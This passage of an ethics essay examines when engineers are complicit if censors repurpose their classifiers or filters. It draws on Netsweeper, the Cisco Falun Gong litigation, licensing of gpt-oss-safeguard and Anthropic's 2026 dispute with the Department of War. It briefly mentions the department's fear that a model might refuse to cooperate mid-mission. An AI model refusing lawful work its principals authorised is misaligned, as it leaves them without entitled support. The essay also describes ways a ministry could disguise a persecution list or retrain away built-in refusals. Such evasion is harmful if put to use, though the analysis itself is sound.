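Complicity requires more than a causal contribution. The staff of the ministry's power station contribute to the persecution, but they aren't accomplices because they have no reason to know about the list. Complicity also differs from joint wrongdoing. If one official chooses the forbidden opinions and another sets the penalties, both are principal wrongdoers, and the engineer would be one too if she helped choose the opinions. An accomplice only helps others do wrong and needn't have caused their decision, so even someone who accepts the voluntary intervention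 principle can accuse the engineer of complicity.

### Lepora and Goodin's factors

Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the political philosopher Robert Goodin propose a way to grade complicity in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). One of their main cases is the refugee camps in Zaire after the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. Men who had taken part in the genocide controlled the camps and lived partly on the aid. Aid workers who stayed knew this and wanted no part in the killers' plans. Lepora and Goodin think that people can be complicit without sharing a wrongdoer's aims, and that complicity is sometimes justified because the lives saved may matter more than the wrong of contributing.

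In their account, a person is complicit if she voluntarily contributes to someone else's wrong and knew, or should have known, that she was doing so. It needn't be certain that the wrong would have failed without her, as long as her contribution might have been essential. How much blame she deserves depends on four factors:

- how bad the principal wrong is (B);
- how responsible she is for her own act (R), which depends on whether she acted freely, knew she was contributing, and knew that the thing she contributed to was wrong;
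- how much she contributed (C), including how central her act was, how close it came to the wrong, whether she could undo it and whether she helped with the planning;
- how far she shared the wrongdoer's purpose (P).

They combine the factors in a rough formula:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × P).

The engineer rejects the censorship, so P is zero and only the first part of the formula remains. If she was innocently ignorant, R is zero and so is the total. Nobody could put real numbers into the formula, since centrality has no unit. It is still useful for showing that blame requires responsibility but not a shared purpose.

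### Kutz's shared plans

In *Complicity* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the bombing of Dresden in February 1945. More than a thousand aircraft took part, and the city would have burned even if any one of them had been absent. If each airman were responsible only for the difference he made, nobody would be responsible for very much. Kutz holds each of them accountable for what they did together, because each intended to do his part in it. On his view, a participant is accountable even if his part is small or useless, and even if he doesn't like the goal and does his part just for the pay.

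The two accounts give the same answer about the published classifier if the engineer took due care, because she had no reason to expect this ministry's list and joined no plan. They differ in the variant with updates. Suppose she learns of the list through a question from the ministry's staff, but sends the next update because the contract requires it, hoping the ministry will drop the list. For Lepora and Goodin she is clearly complicit, since she knows what the update will do and it may well find people the previous version missed.

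Kutz's answer depends on which project the engineer has joined. She might say that her part is to maintain a threat detector and that the censorship is somebody else's project. This is plausible if the ministry is one of several thousand customers who all receive the same file, but much less so if her staff regularly help the ministry work out why the classifier misses jokes about the president.

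The accounts also disagree about helpers whose work goes unused. Suppose a translator eagerly joins the ministry's project and compiles a glossary of dissident slang that nobody opens. Kutz would hold him accountable for the persecution along with everyone else who took part. Lepora and Goodin would say that he contributed next to nothing and that most of his blame comes from sharing the project's purpose.

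Kutz better explains why the translator seems so contemptible, but the account based on knowledge is more useful for engineers who supply rails. Suppliers want to be paid, and they seldom want their customers to persecute anyone. If only participation in the persecution counted as complicity, a supplier could avoid blame by keeping her distance from the customer's plans while delivering everything the customer needs.

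### A scale of involvement

The factors can be arranged into a scale, from the least involved engineer to the most:

1. She publishes a general tool. She has chosen no customer and knows at most that somebody may misuse it, so due care is usually a sufficient defence.
2. She sells the tool to a known abuser. She could refuse this one sale without depriving anyone else of the tool, so the good it does for other users no longer justifies what she does. She has to justify this sale on its own.
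3. She supplies updates and support. Every delivery is a new decision, which she makes with whatever she has learned since the last one. She can't claim that the matter is out of her hands.
4. She adds a feature that mainly helps with abuse, such as a ready-made category for a persecuted group. She has now written part of the forbidden list herself, even if she has no particular victim in mind.
5. She designs the system for the abuse. The customer's aim becomes her specification, and she has done her job well only if the police find the people they are looking for. Lepora, Goodin and Kutz would all condemn her, even if she privately disliked the work.

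The last step is no longer repurposing, and the fourth is already close to that.

The scale ranks involvement, not harm. An engineer at the first step may enable far more persecution than one at the fifth whose system never works. The factors also don't always rise together. In the built-to-order variant, the engineer's contribution is as closely tailored as a designer's, but she believed the contract's claims about threats. Her place on the scale depends on whether she was justified in believing them.

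### Netsweeper's filter and its customers

Commercial internet filters belong in the middle of the scale. Netsweeper, a company in Waterloo, Ontario, sells one to schools, businesses and telecommunications companies. Researchers at the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates censorship and surveillance, have followed the product since 2011. *Planet Netsweeper* (Dalek, Gill and colleagues, 2018) is their most extensive survey of it.

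The filtering software on the customer's network intercepts each request for a website and looks the site up in a database, where Netsweeper has assigned it to a category such as "Gambling", "Viruses" or "Political". The administrator chooses which categories to block and can add other addresses by hand. Netsweeper claimed to have categorised over 10 billion addresses and to add 22 million a day, which no internet provider could easily do for itself.

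Between August 2017 and April 2018, Dalek and colleagues searched the internet for devices that respond as Netsweeper's do. They found 379 addresses in 30 countries, more than half of them in Canada, the United States and Britain. They then focused on ten countries where internet providers serving the general public used the filter: Afghanistan, Bahrain, India, Kuwait, Pakistan, Qatar, Somalia, Sudan, the United Arab Emirates and Yemen. A pupil whose school blocks a website can look at it at home, but a customer of a national provider often has no alternative.

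Much of what these providers blocked was pornography and gambling. They also blocked opposition and human rights websites in Bahrain, independent news in Yemen and, in India, reports about Rohingya refugees. Some of the blocking was probably accidental. In the Emirates and Kuwait, the filter sometimes classed World Health Organization pages, including one on bird flu, as pornography. The researchers couldn't tell whether Netsweeper or a local operator had made the mistake.

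Complicity depends a great deal on who wrote the rule. Of the 2,464 blocked addresses that Dalek and colleagues counted, 1,493, or about 61 per cent, were in the "Custom" category, which operators can fill themselves. Every blocked address in India was in this category. Here Netsweeper is like the engineer whose customer has typed in its own list, because the company supplied the tool for enforcing the list but not the list itself.

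"Alternative Lifestyles" was different because it was one of Netsweeper's own categories. By the company's definition, it could include "non-traditional sexual practices, interests and orientations", even on sites that were not pornographic. The researchers found sites blocked under this heading only in the Emirates, where there were 28, including those of the Human Rights Campaign and a gay men's health centre. They concluded that the category appeared to serve only to help customers block such material. Netsweeper also had an early warning in 2011, when the American Civil Liberties Union complained that a network serving more than 100 school districts in Missouri was using the category to block gay and lesbian websites. The network then stopped doing so. This puts the company at the fourth step of the scale, at least for this feature.

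Dalek and colleagues also tested whether Netsweeper was still providing a service to its customers after selling them the filter. They registered new web addresses, put harmless text on them, and visited some of them from inside the country they were studying. A local filter has no category stored for a site that is only minutes old, so it should request one from Netsweeper's computers, which should then visit the site. In three of the seven tests, on networks in Kuwait, India and Yemen, a second visit came within about two seconds. In earlier tests of this kind, the addresses that the researchers had left unvisited for comparison received no visits. The other four tests produced no second visit, and the researchers don't know why.

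These results suggest that the company was helping to run the filters, including one on a Yemeni provider under the control of an armed rebel group. They don't show that any employee knew what was being blocked. The categorising is automatic, and the same system would serve a school in Ontario. But the company's managers almost certainly knew who their customers were. A 2016 notice from Bahrain's telecommunications regulator indicated that Netsweeper had won a public tender for a "national website filtering solution". Citizen Lab had been publishing reports on such uses for years and sending the company questions. The company could also have refused such customers, since an American competitor, Websense, had earlier stopped serving the same Yemeni provider over government censorship.

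Netsweeper did not answer the early letters. In January 2016 it sued the university and Citizen Lab's director for defamation, seeking $3.5 million, but dropped the case three months later. In April 2018 it replied through its lawyers that it complied with the law in Canada and elsewhere and that it "cannot prevent an end-user from manually overriding its software". It added that the filter had no built-in function for limiting the content that Citizen Lab had highlighted.

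This defence is reasonable for the custom lists. An engineer who hands over a machine that accepts any list can't control what goes into it, though she can choose whom to sell it to. The defence fails for "Alternative Lifestyles", because a customer who ticks a box the manufacturer labelled isn't overriding anything.

Netsweeper (2018) announced in December that it had begun to change its process for categories. VICE's *Netsweeper Says It's Stopped Alternative Lifestyles Censorship* reports that the company said the category no longer existed. Campaigners welcomed this but wanted Citizen Lab to verify it. A filter evidently works without such a category. Gizmodo reported that when a technologist complained that the internet company Cloudflare offered customers an "LGBTQ" category to block, an executive agreed that it shouldn't have been there and said the company was removing it.

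Dalek and colleagues judge Netsweeper by the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which contain a simple scale of their own. Companies should avoid causing or contributing to abuses, and should try to prevent or mitigate abuses directly linked to their products through a business relationship, even if they haven't contributed to them. A supplier at the second or third step can act on this guidance without first admitting complicity.

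### The allegations about the Golden Shield

A lawsuit against the American network company Cisco concerns a system allegedly built to order. Practitioners of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, sued Cisco and two of its executives in 2011. They claimed that the company had helped to build the Golden Shield, a national surveillance system that the authorities used to find, detain and torture believers. No court held a trial on these claims. Judges assume that plaintiffs' allegations are true when deciding whether a suit can continue, so the account that follows consists of allegations, not court findings.

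The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, set out the allegations in *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (2023). Chinese officials wanted a system to track Falun Gong's activity online but lacked the technology. Cisco's chief executive met China's president to discuss it, and the company's brochures at Beijing trade shows advertised its services as useful for the campaign against Falun Gong. In 2001 the authorities chose Cisco to submit a high-level design. Its engineers in California then produced a library of "signatures", patterns of online activity that the system could use to recognise individual believers.

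The plaintiffs also say that Cisco continued to help by putting new Falun Gong signatures into regular software upgrades, maintaining the network and training security officers, including agents of the office that the Communist Party had set up to persecute the movement. The fourteen plaintiffs, thirteen Chinese nationals and one American, say the authorities used this technology to identify them. Two of them sued on behalf of relatives, one who disappeared and one who died of beatings in detention.

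If all this is true, Cisco was at the fifth step, because a signature that recognises Falun Gong believers has no innocent use comparable to catching threats. Cisco has publicly denied customising its products to help with censorship or repression. If it sold China the same equipment it sold everywhere, it belongs at the second or third step, with other companies that supplied a government they knew to be repressive. A trial could have settled which account was right.

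### What the American courts decided

The plaintiffs relied on two statutes. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets foreigners bring claims in federal courts for wrongs that violate international law. The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 allows a victim to sue an individual who "subjects" someone to torture under the authority of a foreign nation.

A trial court dismissed the suit in 2014, but the Ninth Circuit revived the main claims in July 2023. The judges held that a company aids and abets a violation of international law if its assistance has a substantial effect on the violation and it knows that it is assisting. They thought the allegations against Cisco, if true, met both conditions. They also let the torture claim against the executives proceed, but dismissed the other claims against the executives because their own alleged acts had too little connection to the United States.

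The judges had to choose between standards that resemble the two philosophical accounts. Like Lepora and Goodin, they required knowledge but not a shared purpose. In a 2009 case about an oil company in Sudan, another federal appeals court had required that the company act with the purpose of assisting the abuses, which is closer to Kutz's account. A company that builds a surveillance system only for the money might be liable under the knowledge standard but not under the purpose standard.

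One of the three judges, Morgan Christen, dissented in part. She objected that a verdict against Cisco would require an American court to find that Chinese authorities had broken international law, which could affect relations between the two countries. She called her colleagues' analysis of aiding and abetting careful and cogent, and would have joined it in a suitable case.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Cisco on 23 June in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026). Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for a majority of six that the Alien Tort Statute gives courts jurisdiction but creates no right to sue. An earlier decision, *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), had allowed courts to recognise new rights to sue in rare cases. Barrett argued that this power belongs to Congress, that such suits nearly always touch on foreign policy, and that the Court had never used the power. Courts may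 therefore create no further rights to sue under the statute. The majority left alone three old offences that *Sosa* had discussed: piracy, violations of safe conduct and attacks on the rights of ambassadors. The ruling also rules out suits over assistance with a violation when there is no right to sue over the violation itself.

On the torture statute, the majority found that Congress had said nothing about aiding and abetting, and that someone who merely helps a torturer does not "subject" the victim to torture. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Elena Kagan agreed with this result but not all of the reasoning, so the vote was eight to one.

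Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented on both statutes, and Jackson and Kagan joined her on the first. She pointed out that Cisco had not disputed, before the Supreme Court, that international law recognises liability for aiding and abetting these abuses. She was also unpersuaded by the worry about foreign policy, since presidents and Congress had condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong for years, and China, which had objected to an earlier suit of this kind, filed nothing in this one.

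The ruling has a large practical effect because, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026), virtually all claims against companies under the Alien Tort Statute had accused them of aiding and abetting. White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* adds that such cases may now produce fewer settlements, which had been the usual way for plaintiffs to get money. In the classifier case, if an American engineer supplied the ministry, the blogger could no longer use this statute to sue her for helping to persecute him, even if she had designed the system for that purpose.

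None of this shows that Cisco behaved well. The majority's argument concerns the powers of courts, not the company's conduct, and would have been the same if Cisco had admitted every allegation. It would also bar a new claim under the Alien Tort Statute against an official who had ordered arbitrary detentions, without showing that he was innocent. Congress could allow such suits in future without making the same conduct any better or worse. Even the Washington Legal Foundation, which sided with Cisco, described the case as being about the powers of courts. In its *In WLF Victory, Supreme Court Rejects Expansion of Aiding-and-Abetting Liability* (2026), its general counsel praised the justices for declining to go beyond the discretion that federal courts possess.

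The Ninth Circuit ruled only that the plaintiffs had described conduct that would amount to complicity if they could prove it. Its ruling is still the more useful one for an engineer who wants to know what to avoid, because the judges had to say what counts as assistance and knowledge.

### Knowing and substantial help in *Twitter v. Taamneh*

The Supreme Court had discussed those questions in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). It could do so because Congress had passed an anti-terrorism law that expressly lets victims sue anyone who aids and abets certain acts of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". An Islamic State gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub on New Year's Day 2017, and the American family of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. The family argued that the companies had known for years that the group used their platforms to recruit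 and raise money, had removed too few of its accounts, and had recommended its videos to people likely to watch them.

All nine justices ruled for the companies. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the core of aiding and abetting is "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in another's wrong. The companies knew in general that terrorists were among their billions of users, but gave them no special treatment. Their algorithms matched any content with any user who seemed interested. The family didn't allege that the group used the platforms to plan this attack, and most of their complaint was about the companies' failure to act.

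The justices considered knowledge and assistance together, so that more of one can make up for less of the other. They drew on *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which a court held a burglar's partner liable for a murder he committed during a break-in. For five years she had kept the accounts and typed the letters for his trade in stolen goods. She had not known about the murder, but she knew he was doing something criminal. Among other things, the court weighed how much she helped, for how long, how close she was to him and what she knew. Lepora and Goodin use much the same factors.

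The engineer who publishes her classifier resembles Twitter, because she offers the same thing to everyone and has no particular dealings with the ministry. The engineer who knowingly sends the ministry updates for five years is more like the burglar's partner, because her work, though routine, is for one customer whose business she understands.

Netsweeper is harder to classify. Its automatic categorising treats all installations alike, as Twitter's algorithms treated all users. But a company that wins a national tender has chosen its customer, whereas anyone could open a Twitter account. The alleged signatures for Falun Gong differ from Twitter's algorithms because Cisco would have made them for one customer to use against one group.

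*Taamneh* interprets a law about terrorism, so the blogger couldn't rely on it. It also doesn't settle every moral question. The justices worried that a low threshold would make ordinary businesses liable for any crime committed with their services. That is a good reason for courts to be cautious, but it doesn't protect a company from moral criticism if the company leaves a terrorist group's accounts online because removing them costs money.

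Under the decision, suppliers of ordinary goods may still be liable when the sale itself is suspicious. The justices cited *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), about a drug company that sold morphine by post to a doctor in a small town. A typical doctor needed a few hundred tablets a year, and this one ordered thousands every month. His orders were enough evidence that he was selling to addicts, even if the company never saw him do it. An engineer can likewise infer a buyer's purpose from an order. If a ministry says it wants to protect public buildings from threats but asks for enough capacity to read every post in the country, she should ask what the rest of the capacity is for.

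## Publishing, licensing and the control an engineer keeps

The way an engineer releases a supervision tool largely determines what she can later find out about its use and what she can do about it. She can question a suspicious order only if the customer has to order from her. Once she puts a classifier online, a ministry can download it without telling her how many posts it wants to read or why.

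### Four ways to release a rail

The engineer could publish only the method, in a paper that explains how to build a classifier like hers. She could also publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, under either a permissive licence that lets anyone use and change them or a use-restricted licence that permits copying and modification but forbids listed uses. Or she could offer hosted access, keeping the classifier on her servers while customers send her their policies and texts.

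| | What she can see | What she can forbid | What she can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method only | Public reports | Almost nothing | Nothing |
| Weights, permissive licence | Public reports, download counts | Almost nothing | Only her own future releases |
| Weights, use-restricted licence | Public reports, download counts | The listed uses | Breaches she discovers and can take to court |
| Hosted access | Customers, policies and texts | Whatever her terms exclude | Any customer's access |

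Publishing only the method behind a tool leaves the most work for anyone who wants to repurpose it. OpenAI, for example, has outlined how it trained its internal policy-reading classifier by rewarding the model when its verdicts matched those of human experts. A ministry that followed this description would still have to choose a model, hire experts to label examples and pay for the training, all of which it could skip if it had the weights.

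An engineer who hosts her classifier keeps the most control. She can ask customers who they are, read the policies they send and close their accounts. She could have the classifier check each policy for lists of opinions before applying it, although a ministry might conceal its purpose with a word like "extremism". She could also refuse custom policies altogether, as OpenAI does in its hosted Moderation API, whose policies the company fixes in advance.

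This control creates a privacy risk, because a host who can read a ministry's list can also read whatever a newspaper or a women's shelter sends her. Supervising her customers is a kind of surveillance, and a government with power over her could demand the records. She could reduce the risk by deleting the texts after each verdict and keeping only the policies, which reveal more about the customer's purpose and less about private people.

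### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier that applies a written policy, with open weights and a permissive licence. The larger of its two versions runs on a single high-end chip, and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* explains how users can run the model on their own machines. The guide recommends a policy in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what breaks the rules, and four to six short borderline examples. Early tests suggested that the best policy length was 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 English words. Users can ask for a verdict alone, or for a verdict with the number of the broken rule and a short explanation.

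According to the guide, a well-made policy helps the model catch "subtle, coded or indirect violations". Moderators need this because harassers often use code words. People who criticise a government under threat of arrest often use them too.

The Apache 2.0 licence allows anyone to use, modify and deploy the model, including commercially. In the model card, OpenAI describes the classifier as "intended for safety use cases" and recommends its ordinary open models for other purposes. The licence doesn't require users to follow this advice. Even if it did, users would decide what counts as safety, and the ministry would probably describe its list as a public safety policy.

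OpenAI gives practical reasons for letting users write the policy. A gaming forum may want to find posts about cheating, while a review site may want to find fake reviews. New kinds of harm can appear faster than anyone can collect examples and retrain a classifier, and some developers never have enough examples to train one. ROOST, which develops open safety tools and worked with OpenAI on the release, adds a political reason in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*. It welcomes organisations being able to set their own rules instead of having to adopt OpenAI's.

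The same announcement describes the model as a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". ROOST means this as a promise to users. A small platform that builds its moderation around the classifier needn't fear that OpenAI will start charging for it or take it away. But the promise necessarily extends to every other user, including any who use the model against dissidents.

The model has two limitations that would also affect a censor. OpenAI has found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform it, and the model needs so much computing power that it is difficult to run on all of a large platform's content. With its own internal version, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the texts worth examining. A ministry could do the same with keywords, so these limitations would raise its costs but wouldn't protect anyone it was determined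 to find.

The comparison with the ministry is hypothetical. Neither OpenAI nor ROOST reports any misuse of gpt-oss-safeguard in these documents, but the two announcements date from the launch, when there had been little time for misuse. The model card at one point showed 5,595 downloads of the larger version in a month. That count doesn't show which policies the downloaders wrote, so OpenAI may never learn of misuse unless a user or victim reports it publicly or it leaks.

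### Licences that forbid uses

A use-restricted licence is meant to keep the weights open while forbidding the worst uses. The best-known family is the Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that recognises bacterial diseases, whose licence might forbid anyone to rely on it alone for a diagnosis. The Hippocratic License, which the software developer Coraline Ada Ehmke created, is more general and forbids uses that violate human rights.

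Such a licence has to bind everyone who receives the software, or the ministry could get its copy from someone who had agreed to nothing. RAIL licences for models therefore typically require anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, to impose the same restrictions on the recipient. If a university adapts the engineer's classifier and gives it to a contractor, who gives it to the ministry, the original list of forbidden uses should bind each recipient. The contractor breaks the licence if he passes on the classifier without those restrictions.

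These licences are not open source in the usual sense. Two of the ten criteria in the Open Source Initiative's Open Source Definition forbid discrimination, one against persons or groups and the other against fields of endeavour. A licence that excludes police surveillance discriminates against a field of endeavour, whatever the reason. Under these criteria, users don't have to check whether each author approves of their work. A program may contain hundreds of components, and if every author banned a different activity, a hospital might need a lawyer to find out whether it could use the program.

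Many developers have nevertheless chosen such licences. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI*, Daniel McDuff and colleagues (2024) report that about 40,000 software and model repositories had responsible AI licences by the end of 2023, including well-known models such as the image generator Stable Diffusion. This figure does not measure compliance, and developers who choose these licences may never check whether anyone obeys them.

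Evidence of enforcement is much scarcer. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a dispute about free software for model railways, a US federal appeals court held that breaking an open licence's conditions can infringe copyright. But those conditions concerned crediting the authors and noting changes, which anyone can check by looking at the copied files, whereas the files don't show whether someone has used them for a forbidden purpose. It is also uncertain whether copyright protects a model's weights, since a training process sets them rather than a human author.

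License restrictions are also hard to word. Gagnon and colleagues point out that authors choose their restrictions at release, sometimes in ambiguous terms, and can't anticipate every use they will later regret. If an engineer forbids "censorship", the ministry may call its work moderation. If she forbids "identifying people by their political opinions", she rules out the ministry's use, but perhaps also that of a researcher who wants to show that a platform deletes one party's posts more often than another's.

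### Taking a licence back

An engineer who used a permissive licence may want to withdraw it once she learns about the ministry's list. Gagnon and colleagues, most of whom are lawyers, explain that she generally can't. The permissions in most open-source licences are expressly irrevocable, though the short MIT and BSD licences have no clause on revocation. Apache 2.0 ends a user's patent rights if the user sues somebody for patent infringement over the software, and version 3 of the GPL, another common licence, ends the rights of users who break its terms. None of these provisions lets an author withdraw permission from a user who has kept to the licence, and using the software for censorship doesn't breach a permissive licence.

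The engineer can publish her next version on stricter terms, but people who already have the old one can keep using and sharing it. In 2024, Microsoft released the language model WizardLM 2 under an Apache licence, then deleted it because the company had not tested it for toxic output. By then, others had downloaded and shared it.

The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' freedom to run and change software, holds that software isn't free if the developer can revoke the licence when the user has done nothing wrong. The ministry has obviously done something wrong, but Gagnon and colleagues take "wrong" to mean a breach of the licence.

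One proposal is a new type of licence that a software author can modify or revoke. The author could require all users to install a newer version, accept additional restrictions or stop using the software. To prevent abuse, the author would have to act in good faith, treat all users alike and give them time to comply. Users would have to pass on notice of any change to anyone who got the software from them.

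The example given for the proposed licence is a model that analyses body movements to prevent accidents at work. Its developer learns that somebody is using its analysis of how people walk for mass surveillance. She could ban that use for everyone with 30 days' notice, or revoke the licence if too many other abuses seemed possible.

The equal-treatment rule suits honest users better than it suits the engineer. She couldn't single out the ministry, so she would have to define a forbidden use precisely enough to rule out the list but broadly enough to apply to everyone. Thirty days is reasonable for a factory that has to replace a safety system, but the police could make many arrests in that time.

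A notice would not switch off the ministry's copy in any case. Gagnon and colleagues concede that git, the system most code-sharing platforms use, has no "kill switch" and that copies send no information back to the original. They suggest that users could sign up for a newsletter announcing changes. This would help a conscientious company that had missed the news, but the ministry is unlikely to sign up.

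Gagnon and colleagues accept that some developers would also avoid software that its author could take away. The power to revoke can attract pressure too. If the engineer could make everyone stop using her classifier, a government might try to force her to do so when an opposition website was relying on it to remove death threats.

### Whether losing control ends responsibility

An engineer who has published her classifier might argue as follows:

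1. People are responsible only for what they can control.
2. She can't control what the ministry does with its copy.
3. She is therefore not responsible for what the ministry does with it.

The argument works for some senses of responsibility. Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so the engineer who published her tool has no duty to delete the ministry's copy or stop its software. Her position differs from that of an engineer who sells updates and can cancel the next one. But she may still be able to do other things, such as warn people, and the argument doesn't apply to those.

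An engineer's lack of control over a tool after publication doesn't excuse her from blame, because she controlled its release. A man who lights a firework in a dry field can't steer it, but he could have chosen not to light it, so if the field burns, we ask what he knew at the time. The engineer's responsibility likewise depends on whether she took due care when she published. If she did, she can defend herself on that basis without arguing that later uses were beyond her control.

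The argument would also reward the wrong behaviour. If a lack of control were enough to remove responsibility, the engineer who sells updates could hear about the list and escape her responsibility by uploading the latest version for everyone. The ministry would keep its classifier and other ministries would get one too, yet she would supposedly be less responsible than before.

### Giving up control as a choice

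Her critics might argue instead that she has to answer for giving up control. She could have hosted the classifier or supplied it only to customers she had checked, and she knew that publishing it would rule out both options. The critics would be right that she owes people a reason for her choice, but she may have a good one.

ROOST's promise of permanence is one reason to publish a tool rather than host it, since users can rely on it more if its maker can't take it back. A lack of money is another, because hosting requires servers, security and somebody to examine suspicious customers. A student who builds a classifier in her spare time may have to either publish it or leave it on her laptop. OpenAI already runs hosted services, so it had more options and owes a fuller explanation.

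An engineer may also doubt that she would use her control well. If she hosts the classifier but never checks how customers use it, she can prevent harm but won't know when to step in. She would then be easier to blame than if she had published the classifier, even though she had protected people no better.

The most important reason for an engineer not to publish a classifier immediately is that she can't take the weights back once she releases them. She can instead host the classifier for a year, see who uses it and then release the weights. If she is very uncertain about misuse, this is a reason to begin with limited access, at least when she can afford the hosting. Small platforms must then either wait for the release or accept her supervision until it happens. If she already has good evidence about how people will use the tool, she may learn little from waiting.

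### The EU's new liability rules

Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, both commerce and control affect who pays for harm. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage from defects even if they were not at fault.

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a student who publishes such a classifier as a hobby is not liable under it. If a company builds her classifier into a product it sells, the company, not the student, can be liable for a defect in her code.

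An engineer who publishes her source code but charges for the software can't rely on the exclusion. She generally can't rely on it either if she supplies the software in return for personal data, unless she uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Gagnon and colleagues warned of such exceptions before the EU adopted the final text. It is less clear how a court would treat a free release by a company that makes its money from related services.

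Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when they placed the product on the market. They lose this defence if the defect was within their control and came from an update or the lack of an update needed for safety. An engineer who sells updates can therefore be liable for longer than one who hands over a finished product.

This would do little for the blogger. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. A night in a cell is not in itself any of these harms. He would also have to show that the classifier was defective, and it may have worked correctly when it found his post.

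### The case for openness

Outside scrutiny is one of the main benefits of open weights. Researchers can test a published classifier on as many texts as they like, without the maker's permission, and report errors such as mistaking a dialect for aggression or missing threats in a minority language. ROOST argues that closed systems concentrate risk. If the blogger's lawyer wanted to show that the classifier had misread a joke, being able to run the same model would help him greatly.

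However, people can use an open tool in ways that outsiders can't examine. Anyone can inspect gpt-oss-safeguard, but only the ministry could read the list it had given the model. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, likewise warn that openness alone doesn't guarantee accountability.

Access for small platforms is a more certain gain. A forum for people with a rare disease may have two volunteer moderators and no money for thousands of labelled examples. With an open policy-reading classifier, they can write a page of rules and run the model themselves. Hosted access might be cheaper, but it would mean sending members' medical histories to another company.

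Freedom from one company's rules matters to people who distrust governments as well as to those who distrust companies. If most of the world's forums relied on a single hosted classifier, a government that wanted to suppress an opinion would only have to pressure one company. Coordinating thousands of independent copies, each with its own policy, would be much harder. So although releasing the classifier lets the ministry use it, the release also makes it harder for any ministry to control the classifiers that others use.

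Smith and colleagues also point to research that attributes many harms of AI to how capable and widely available models are, whether or not they are open. Critics of a release should therefore estimate its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what closed models and older technology already make possible. For example, gpt-oss-safeguard can be compared with OpenAI's ordinary open models, which can also read a policy and judge a text. OpenAI reports that the specialised versions were more accurate when applying several policies at once. If someone misused them, the specialised release would have contributed only this improvement and the convenience that goes with it.

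The defenders of openness disagree about how far it should go. Smith and colleagues held a workshop on the future of open AI, for which 75 people from universities, government, companies and charities registered. Some proposals would have made openness compulsory for companies' models, while others would have limited it where it could cause harm. One would make openness the norm for publicly funded systems, with narrow exceptions where it could endanger vulnerable groups. Such an exception could cover a classifier fine-tuned to recognise members of a persecuted religion. The case for exempting a general policy-reading classifier is much weaker, because vulnerable groups also need protection from the threats it catches.

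### What restrictions achieve against a state

A use-restricted licence depends on courts to enforce it, and the ministry may control the courts in its own country. The engineer could sue in hers, but many countries limit lawsuits against foreign governments. Even if she won, a ministry that has the weights could ignore the judgment and the licence and keep using them.

The licence may still influence people who work for the ministry. A contractor with offices in several countries has a reputation to lose and assets a court can reach, so it may refuse to install the classifier for a forbidden use. An employee who objects to the project can cite the licence as a reason to stop. These effects are uncertain, but writing the restriction takes the engineer almost no effort, and a ministry without skilled staff may depend on such people.

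An engineer could also try to build the restriction into the model by training the classifier to reject lists of political opinions. This might deter a user in a hurry, but a determined ministry that had the weights could retrain the model or disguise the list as a policy on false information.

Hosted access is more effective because the supplier can cut off a user without going to court. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic, the AI company he leads, gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to stop firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party from using its model Claude. This is the company's own account. A supplier can withhold only its own product, so those firms could presumably turn to other models, and a government with authority over the supplier can retaliate.

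### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

In 2026 Anthropic clashed with the US government over two restrictions on Claude, which American defence and intelligence agencies were already using. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, set out its position in a strategy memorandum on 9 January (Department of War, 2026). R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes the memorandum's instruction to put "any lawful use" terms into the department's contracts for AI services within 180 days. The department was also to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

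Anthropic wanted to exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei called mass surveillance of Americans incompatible with democratic values. He argued that some of it was legal only because the law had not kept up with AI, which can combine purchased records of people's movements and web browsing into a picture of anyone's life. His main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that current AI is too unreliable, and he did not rule them out permanently. He accepted that the military makes military decisions and that the department may choose other suppliers.

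By his account, the department threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label the company a "supply chain risk" and use the Defense Production Act to force it to drop the restrictions. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied the label under two laws. Anthropic sued, claiming the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety.

Supporters of the Department of War objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations its technology may be used for. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argued that a supplier who keeps such control creates uncertainty in critical operations. The department feared that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during a mission, according to *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a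 summary by the law firm Steptoe.

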